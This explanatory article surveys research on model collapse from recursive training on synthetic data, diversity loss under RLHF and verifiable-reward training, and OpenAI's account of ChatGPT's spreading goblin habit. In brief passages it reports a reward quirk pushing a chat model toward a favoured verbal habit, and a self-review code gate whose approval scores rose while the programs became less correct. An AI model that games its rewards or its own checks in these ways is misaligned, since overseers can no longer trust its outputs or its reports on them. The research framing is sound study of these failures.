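Fresh data are also much less effective against selection than against drift. In the earlier example, sampling at temperature 0.5 raised answer A from 60% to 99.8% in four rounds. If 10% of each round's data were fresh, A would still climb to about 96%, and B would fall from 40% to 4%. H would fall to about a sixth of its original value, whereas the same share of fresh data keeps 95% of it under drift alone.

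### How thin the human share can become

Real training sets keep old data while adding new examples, and developers often can't tell which of the new examples are human. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives the exact condition under which a model trained this way recovers the true distribution, at least when that distribution is a bell curve. In the paper's setup, each round adds a mix of real samples and samples from the current model, and the next model is fitted to the whole pool without distinguishing between them.

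The important quantity is the share of the pool that consists of newly arrived real data:

fresh share = (real fraction of the new batch) × (new batch's fraction of the pool).

The synthetic samples in a batch repeat the current error in the mean, while the real samples pull the mean toward the truth. Apart from new sampling noise, each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 minus the fresh share, which is the fraction of the batch that is real. Over many rounds, the starting error shrinks to zero if the fresh shares add up to infinity, but part of it never disappears if their sum is finite. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean, the variance and the whole fitted curve converge to the truth if and only if that sum is infinite.

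When batches are equal in size, the new batch's fraction of the pool falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the round. A constant real fraction, however small, passes the test because the sum of 1/t is infinite. The real fraction can even shrink towards zero if it shrinks slowly enough. A real fraction of 1/ln(t + 2) passes, while 1/√t fails. At round 10,000, the first schedule still has about 11% real data in each batch, and the second has 1%.

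Under the failing schedule, the total amount of real data still grows without limit. An estimate from the real samples alone would recover the truth, but the growing number of synthetic samples prevents the pooled estimate from doing so. The pooled estimate's error still stays bounded. Even with no fresh data, the expected squared error of the mean stays between one and two times that of the first model.

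Passing the test may be of little practical use if convergence is too slow. When less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/(pool size), as it would with real data alone, although it is larger by a constant factor. When the synthetic fraction α is above half, the error falls only as

1/(pool size)^(2(1 − α)).

The slowdown occurs because two errors shrink at different rates. New sampling noise contributes a squared error that falls as 1/(pool size), but the error that synthetic samples pass on falls more slowly once they are the majority. Halving the squared error requires a pool 32 times as large when 90% of the samples are synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as large when 99% are.

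Turgeman and Tirer also retrained a diffusion model on small photographs, testing several fixed fractions of synthetic data. Image quality improved on its starting level whenever some of the new data were real, but more slowly as the synthetic fraction rose. At high synthetic fractions, it eventually stopped improving, which the bell-curve theory doesn't predict. They suggest the simple model and training method may be responsible.

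### When more data stop helping

A less hopeful result comes from Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, who proved that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They too studied linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture. If p is the synthetic share of n examples, the error on real data is approximately

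σ²d/n + p²c²,

where c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic outputs differs from the true one. The first term vanishes as the dataset grows. The second doesn't depend on n at all.

If σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, then with 10% synthetic data the second term is 0.01, and the first falls to that level at 10,000 examples. Beyond that, more data could at most halve the error. With 1% synthetic data, the two terms are equal at a million examples. "Collapse" here means that additional data stop helping, which is a much milder failure than a model's output degenerating into a list of jackrabbits.

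The theorem assumes that c² stays the same while the dataset grows. But in the loops studied by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Turgeman and Tirer, the mismatch comes from the generator's sampling error, so a generator trained on more data produces synthetic data with a smaller c². The results are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the flaws in synthetic data diminish as models improve. Sampling error does diminish, but a flaw caused by a fixed generation setting, such as always using a low temperature, may not.

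Dohmatob and colleagues tested the prediction on small networks that read handwritten digits, and found that as the synthetic share rose, adding data helped less and then stopped helping. They also trained GPT-2 models on simple stories mixed with synthetic versions of them. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the improvement from further data, and they expected a plateau to follow. In theory, giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem, because their best weight approaches zero as the dataset grows.

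When GPT-2 models were trained only on synthetic stories, larger models did better with training sets of up to about 30 billion tokens. Beyond that, smaller models did better because the larger ones had learned more of the synthetic data's peculiarities.

### Bags that no longer look typical

Average error can also hide a change within a category. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator on small pictures of T-shirts (80%) and bags (20%). Each round used 128 pictures. In the main comparison, 72 were fresh real pictures and the previous model generated the other 56.

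The researchers used a fixed classifier to count the bags and a "core" of typical bags, those that the classifier scored at least as highly as the median real bag it had recognised. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the core had shrunk to 57% of its original share, a decline that the total number of bags would not have revealed.

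That figure comes from runs in which Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the codes behind the synthetic pictures. In each round, the noise turned some T-shirts into images that the classifier labeled as bags, and made many typical bags less typical. In the count of bags, the converted T-shirts offset the loss of typical bags. Without added noise, the core kept 82% of its original share.

Over half the data in every round were fresh, so drift should have removed only about 1% of H, and drift doesn't tend to reduce the average share of typical bags. The loss must therefore have come mainly from the generator and the noise. The experiment was very small and discarded earlier pictures, but it shows that a large share of fresh data doesn't fully protect a rare category when each round distorts it in the same direction.

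### Which disputes are about words

Some of these findings seem to conflict only because researchers use "collapse" for different outcomes. The eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues identified fall into three groups:

- Average error on real data rises at all, rises catastrophically, or rises without limit.
- The output changes shape. Its variance vanishes, its tail disappears, its clusters merge or go missing, or it contains material unlike anything in the original data.
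- Additional training data help less than they would if all the data were real.

When data accumulate, error in the regression rises by at most 64% and then levels off. This is collapse if any rise counts, but not if the rise must be unlimited. The same is true of the floor in *Strong Model Collapse*, where error stops falling but doesn't grow without limit. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say that such a model had avoided collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues say that it has collapsed in a strong form. Both groups describe error that levels off above what real data alone would give, so this part of their disagreement is about what "collapse" means.

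Definitions also differ in whether they refer to the average of many runs or to a single run. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) uses a single run because it focuses on developers who train a model once and cannot average over many attempts. The choice matters for the bell curve when each generation's data replace the last, because its variance vanishes in any single run but not on average.

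Even with a shared vocabulary, researchers would still disagree about how much human data future training sets will contain, whether the flaws in synthetic data will persist, and how much of the tail will disappear. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast that average error won't rise catastrophically or without limit for models trained on growing pools of real and synthetic data. They expect some rare real data to be lost, though they don't know how much or how quickly, and think the benefit of additional data may change. Schaeffer also co-wrote both studies that tested accumulation, so these are not three independent sources of support.

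The position paper's argument about timing is weaker. In a loop that copies frequencies exactly, the expected number of rounds before only one type remains is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original data. The public web may hold about a quadrillion tokens of text, so the paper concludes that people could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. But this calculation covers only drift, and the image generators described earlier deteriorated far faster than they would have from drift alone. Rare cases also disappear long before everything else does, as the paper points out.

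### Filtering the synthetic data

One remedy is to detect and remove synthetic examples. Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much a perfect detector would help in their bell-curve loop. The gain is limited if less than half of each batch is synthetic. With 90 to 95% synthetic data and a pool of a million samples, keeping only the real ones would be equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in the number of independent real samples. They cite Drayson and colleagues' experiments as evidence that detection can greatly reduce collapse, but note that reliable detection remains unsolved.

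A filter can instead remove bad synthetic examples. For code, a compiler or tests can do some of this filtering without relying on the model's judgement. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared several filters in four code-writing models with between 1.1 and 7 billion weights. In each of five rounds, a model generated programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection.

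Two of the gates used fixed outside rules. One accepted any program that Python could compile, and the other rejected short or repetitive programs. In the two self-review gates, the model scored 20,000 programs and kept the top-scoring quarter. One gate based the score on the model's perplexity on each program, and the other in effect asked the model whether the program was good or bad.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt in two sets of programming tests, HumanEval+ and then MBPP+. For each model, it includes the outside gate and the self-review gate that did best on HumanEval+ after five rounds.

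| Model | Start | No gate | Outside gate | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

Every model ended far below its starting point, regardless of the gate. On HumanEval+, three of the four models did best with self-review. On MBPP+, two did best with no gate.

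Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification, and their theoretical reason is sound. If a model comes to approve everything it is likely to write, its reviews no longer change the training data, and the loop runs as if it had no gate. In their clearest case, the model's approval scores rose while its programs became less correct. But the benchmark results don't show that outside gates work better, partly because the ones tested were weak, since a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

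In the last round for Qwen2.5-Coder, the compile gate accepted about 90% of programs, while self-review accepted 25%. When the researchers ran the accepted programs, 90% of those from the compile gate ran without crashing, compared with 32% of those from self-review and 33% with no gate. They used these runs only to evaluate the programs, not to select them. The compile gate succeeded at what it tested for, but that wasn't enough to preserve the models' ability to solve problems.

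### AI text on the web and in training sets

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that found AI-generated content made up as much as 40% of popular sites such as Quora. If 40% of every new batch were synthetic, the bell-curve loop would still converge at its normal rate, because the synthetic share would be below half. But 40% is a high figure for particular sites, not an average for new web text. Developers also filter what they collect, so the share in a training set may differ from the share on the web.

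Text on the web comes from many models, but most experiments on collapse use only one. Vu and colleagues studied several models that each train partly on private data and partly on a shared pool of all the models' output. Training on the pool can help a model, because other models' output may contain something its own data lacked. It can also make the models more alike on the tasks they share.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a condition for damage to spread through such a network. A model collapses if a chain of training data leads to it from a model that has no stable source of its own. A model trained entirely on synthetic data can therefore remain stable if the model that produced the data learned only from stable sources.

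Companies disclose too little for outsiders to apply these results to their current models. Vu and colleagues reviewed what the developers of three model families published. Meta named the datasets behind its first Llama model, including Wikipedia, books and a large crawl of the web. For Llama 4, in 2025, it described only a mixture of public data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI listed its main sources for GPT-3 and gave none for GPT-4. The earlier lists do show that developers reuse old datasets when they train new models, which is closer to accumulating data than to replacing it.

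Some developers add synthetic data on purpose. Microsoft trained Phi-1.5 partly on synthetic "textbook" material, and Phi-3 on public web data and text written by language models. Such material has a known origin, unlike AI text that a crawler collects by chance, so the developer can check it, limit its share or remove it before the next round of training.

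## Chat models trained on preference scores, and ChatGPT's goblins

A developer who checks synthetic text before training on it selects some outputs over others. Chat models go through a more thorough selection, in which a second model scores their answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The answers usually improve, but they can also become more alike, and a quirk in the scoring can affect many of them. In 2025 and 2026, one such quirk led ChatGPT to mention goblins more and more often.

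### From ratings to a narrower model

Companies commonly train chat models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages. First, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each answer a numerical reward. The difference between two rewards represents the chance that a rater would prefer the higher-reward answer. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, and a difference of 1 means 73%. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the chat model to produce answers that get higher rewards from the reward model.

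A reward model may give high scores to strange text that nobody would want, so developers subtract a penalty that grows as the chat model moves away from its starting point. Let p_ref(y) be the starting model's probability of giving answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, r(y) the reward and b the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise the average, over the trained model's answers, of

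r(y) − b ln(p(y)/p_ref(y)).

Moving a little probability from one answer to another raises this average if the expression is larger for the second answer. At the optimum no such move can help, so the expression must have the same value for every answer. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/b),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, but small differences in reward can have large effects. Kirk and colleagues set b to 0.05. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, raters would prefer it only 52.5% of the time, yet training multiplies its odds against the other by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. Two answers that started level would end at 88% and 12%.

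Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters give familiar text an advantage of this kind. They use the starting model's own probabilities as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

r(y) = u(y) + a ln p_ref(y),

where u(y) is the answer's real usefulness and a is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the optimum gives

p(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + a/b) exp(u(y)/b).

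Suppose two answers are equally useful, and the starting model gives one 60% of the time and the other 40%. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, the power is 5. The ratio between the answers rises from 1.5 to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so their shares become 88% and 12%. The effective number of answers falls from 1.96 to 1.43. For single-token answers, this has the same effect as sampling the starting model at temperature 0.2.

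The penalty stops the narrowing at that point. But if the developer repeated the process starting from the newly trained model, with raters whose tastes hadn't changed, the power would rise to 9 and the first answer's share to about 97%.

### How strongly raters favour familiar text

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured each answer's typicality by how probable it was under a large model with no chat training. Each standard deviation increase in typicality multiplied an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 1.42, or by 1.47 when they measured typicality with a different model.

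In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the pairs weren't matched for correctness and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset. Even in the matched pairs, the more typical answers may have been clearer, which raters would be right to reward.

The estimate of a was 0.57 with the first model. Zhang and colleagues fitted a to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimate has to be divided by the number of tokens in the answer. With b = 0.05, the power for answers of 100 tokens would be 1 + 0.57/(0.05 × 100), or about 1.11, which is roughly equivalent to sampling at temperature 0.9. For answers of ten tokens, it would be 2.14. Without the division, it would be 12.4 at any length. The bias seems to be real, but on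 these figures it would narrow the range of long answers only modestly.

Collecting more ratings won't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model matching the raters perfectly would still score conventional answers higher, because the raters prefer them.

Reward models also make errors of their own. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among answers of similar quality. Some of that decline is a statistical effect, since a narrower range of quality lowers the correlation by itself. But when people consider two answers equally good, any difference in their reward scores is an error, and training can turn it into a large difference in how often the chat model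 gives each answer.

### Which stage of training reduces variety

Kirk and colleagues measured the loss of variety in a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights that summarised Reddit posts. They used about 120,000 posts with summaries for supervised fine-tuning and 64,000 human comparisons for the reward model. They then generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at temperature 1. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

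Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though by much less. To see whether the reward model alone was responsible, the researchers had the supervised model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one with the highest reward. Summaries of different posts stayed as varied in wording and meaning, so the reinforcement learning itself must have contributed.

The RLHF model's summaries were less varied, but it performed better. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated its summaries above the reference summaries more often than it did the supervised model's. This was true for Reddit posts and also for news articles, a kind of text neither model had trained on. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between diversity and generalisation (good performance on new kinds of input). However, they found the loss of diversity only in summarisation. Initial tests on models that followed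 general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures were designed for shorter texts.

They tried values of b from 0.01 to 1 and found that stronger penalties reduced variety, and generally performance too. This conflicts with the formula, under which a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to its starting point and so preserve variety. The formula describes the optimum, which a limited training run may not reach, so developers can't count on a stronger penalty to preserve variety.

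Much of the loss may also happen before any preference training. Zhang and colleagues studied Tulu 3, a 70-billion-weight model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They had each version continue poems and scored diversity as 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between pairs of continuations. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model, before any fine-tuning, to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same theoretical optimum as training with one, then roughly halved the score to 10.8%. About 70% of the total fall came from supervised fine-tuning, and a bias in people's preferences can't explain that part.

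Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Depending on the model and dataset, it can leave a model's output more varied than the target data, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Formatting may also reduce variety. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the templates chat models use to mark who is speaking make their answers more alike, even at high temperatures.

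### Asking for several answers at once

The narrowing doesn't necessarily erase the alternatives from a model. Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five answers and the probability of each. They reason that a model asked for one joke tends to give the most typical joke, while the most typical response to a request for several jokes with their probabilities is a varied set. When they asked a model three times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", all three stories were about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With the new prompt, the stories were about an email from a friend, the last star going out and a DJ who collapsed during a song.

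They also had people rate pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list gave almost all of the benefit, but the probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. On the final preference-trained version of Tulu, the method kept poems about two thirds as diverse as the base model's, compared with less than a quarter as diverse for ordinary requests. Larger models gained more, and smaller ones sometimes wrote worse answers because the prompt was harder for them to follow.

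For questions with many short factual answers, simply asking a model to list them all may work better than verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two methods. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, it covered 93% of the valid ones with the simple request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the figures were 92% and 89%.

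The choice of prompt can also affect later models if developers train them on the answers. Zhang and colleagues had two models each write 1,000 mathematics problems with every prompting method. A third model solved the problems, and the team fine-tuned three smaller models on the solutions. Before this training, the smaller models averaged 32.8% on three mathematics tests. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with problems requested in lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling. The experiment covered only one round of training, but it shows that narrow synthetic data can make a model worse even when another model supplies careful solutions.

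Developers can also try to preserve variety during training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that favours good but rare answers when choosing which comparisons to train on, and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues found that switching to another chat model may not help much when one repeats itself. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, based on real messages to chatbots, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They then scored how similar the answers were, with a maximum of 1 for texts with the same meaning. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to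 0.82.

Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues call this sameness an "Artificial Hivemind", and worry that it could make people's thinking more uniform. They suggest that the models may have been trained on shared data or on synthetic text, but they don't establish a cause.

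Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional plot, the answers from 25 models seemed to form two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined answers from 43 of the original models and found only one dominant idea. The river appeared in 90% of the answers, while weaving was one of many rare comparisons, at 3%. The models were therefore even more uniform on this request than the two groups suggested. But answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models.

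Their more important objection is that two answers to the same request can score as highly similar even if they express different ideas, because they share a topic and often a format. Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of randomly paired answers, between 0.1 and 0.2, as a reference point, though they note that it isn't a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do seem to repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

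Neither team has a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Human answers might also be alike, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The survey of one-word answers described earlier did include people, and its results support the claim that models' answers are more alike than people's, though only for a very simple task.

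Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the request would help. The most effective prompts, such as one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance.

### How the goblins spread

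Preference scores can also make a rare habit common, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. OpenAI described the case in *Where the goblins came from* (2026). It first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after releasing GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so the company began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Since the release, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company didn't yet consider this alarming.

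The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. One of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as a response from the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explained part of the habit, but not why it had grown from one model to the next. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A small advantage could have been enough. With b at 0.05, an extra reward of 0.1 would multiply the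 odds of a goblin by about 7.4. The comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves earned the higher scores, because the outputs may also have differed in other ways, such as how playful they were overall.

A third of the mentions came from responses that didn't use the Nerdy personality. To find out why, OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. Mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them, even though the reward applied only to the Nerdy personality. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so a habit learned in one setting can easily carry over to another.

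OpenAI uses some of the text its models generate during reinforcement learning for supervised fine-tuning, so text containing a rewarded habit could later become an example for the model to copy. When the company searched the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

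### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4's responses fell. The drop alone doesn't confirm the role of the reward, because the personality had produced two thirds of the mentions and retiring it would have reduced them whatever their cause. For later training, the company removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out data containing creature words. Such a filter has to be selective, or it could also remove ordinary text about folklore or wildlife.

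These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed the mentions as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. Such an instruction changes the output without removing the tendency from the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

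GPT-5.5 could have acquired the habit from the reward, the recycled examples, or both. OpenAI doesn't describe training otherwise identical models with and without those examples, so it isn't clear how much the recycling contributed.

### Was it model collapse?

The episode involved a loop in which one model's output helped to train another, and some commentators have called it model collapse. But model collapse begins with the loss of rare cases, and here a rare word became more common. OpenAI reported no general loss of ability, and said that this fault, unlike many, hadn't shown up as a sharp fall in test scores. Goblin metaphors may have replaced others, which would be a small case of mode collapse, but OpenAI didn't report how varied the metaphors were.

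The cause also differed from the sampling error behind the simplest forms of model collapse. Random drift wouldn't consistently favour goblins in most of the audited datasets, so that pattern points to selection. More human writing would have diluted the recycled examples, but the reward would have kept favouring new goblins.

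## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Rewards for style or helpfulness depend on people's preferences. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward a model for being right. They use a verifier, a check from outside the model such as a known answer or a set of tests, and every correct answer earns the same reward, whatever its style. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It has greatly improved models' reasoning, but it also tends to make their answers more alike, and some models afterwards fail on problems they had occasionally solved before.

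### One step of training

Much of this research uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy in the name is the set of probabilities with which the model chooses its next token. One training step, as Ba, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), goes like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
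2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and the tokens in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Right answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, no answer is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem.

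Developers often update the model several times on the same batch of answers. GRPO uses a method called clipping to keep these updates from changing the model too much. It divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Once this ratio leaves a set range, usually 0.8 to 1.2, the token gets no further push in that direction. A helpful token that starts at 1% gets no upward push beyond 1.2%, while one that starts at 50% can be pushed up to 60%.

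### Why the model's choices narrow

Policy entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the text it writes. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy entropy of a mathematics model with 7 billion weights fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero during training, with most of the drop in the first 50 steps.

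The reason lies in how an update changes the logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, traced the change in entropy to a covariance. For a small update, the entropy at one position in the text changes by about

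ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln p, Δz),

where p is a token's probability and Δz is the change in its logit. The covariance weights each token by its probability, and it is positive when likely tokens gain more than unlikely ones. Logits rise or fall with the advantage, so entropy falls when the likely tokens are also the better ones.

Take a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The likelier token leads to more correct answers, so its advantage is +0.1 and the other's is −0.4. If an update adds these amounts to the logits, the covariance is

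0.8 × ln 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 × (−0.4) ≈ 0.11.

The probabilities move to 87% and 13%, and entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.39, as the formula predicts. If the signs of the advantages were reversed, making the rarer token the better one, the probabilities would move to 71% and 29%, and entropy would rise to 0.60. But a trained language model's likely tokens are usually its better ones, and Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

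*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) checked the formula against successive saved versions of models from 11 training runs. The formula correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the cause more directly. Entropy was 0.015 in a run that left out all answers with a negative advantage and 0.88 in a run that left out all those with a positive advantage, so rewarding successes causes most of the narrowing.

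Random drift contributes alongside selection. As in preference training, answers with equal rewards should keep their relative proportions, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an ideal update with a verifier. But real updates rely on a handful of samples. If 90% of a model's correct answers use one method, a group with four correct answers will contain only that method 66% of the time, and the update then reinforces no other. The paper also shows that this sampling noise can lower the expected entropy even when the average update is zero.

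### A predictable ceiling

In training runs that did nothing to protect entropy, Cui and colleagues found that one curve linked policy entropy H to the test score R:

R = −a exp(H) + b.

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. Here exp(H) is the effective number of tokens the model chooses between, and each reduction in that number raises the score by a proportional amount. The number can't fall below 1, so the score can't exceed b − a. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.9, for example, a model scores 24% at an entropy of 0.5 and 46% at 0.1, and can't score above 50%.

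Cui and colleagues studied 11 models from four families. The first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the models' eventual gains. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted scores over the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point. A developer could therefore estimate early how little a long run would add.

The fit doesn't prove that a model must give up entropy to improve. Entropy falls and scores rise during the same training, so a curve could link them even if neither caused the other. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding a reward for entropy whenever it fell below its starting level. Under the law, a model held near that level should barely improve. Instead, its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, slightly more than with ordinary GRPO. The ceiling therefore applies to runs without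 entropy control, like those Cui and colleagues studied, and other forms of training may exceed it.

A model with very low entropy can stop learning because its answers become so similar that they earn similar rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent, a model that answers questions by querying a search engine, whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. The effective number of choices per token fell only from 1.21 to 1.07, but the choices multiply, so over 100 tokens the effective number of equally likely texts fell from about 146 million to about 1,100. The answers in each group came to earn similar rewards, which left the agent little to learn from. The program kept running without any sign of an error, but further steps would only have reinforced the same habits.

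### Counting problems solved in many attempts

A single attempt can't show whether a model has lost a solution that it used to find occasionally. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose training makes a model much better at problem A but much worse at problem B:

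| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on A | 30% | 90% |
| Success per attempt on B | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 17.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@5 | 53% | 50% |
| Average pass@100 | 99.7% | 55% |

The trained model does far better when each model gets one attempt. With five or more attempts, the original solves more problems on average, because it still has a reasonable chance of solving B.

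Researchers don't know p, so they draw n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the fraction is the chance that k of the n answers, chosen at random, are all wrong. With one correct answer out of ten, the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. In practice, a high pass@k is useful only if something, such as a proof checker or a good set of tests, can pick out the correct answer.

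### Does training add abilities or remove them?

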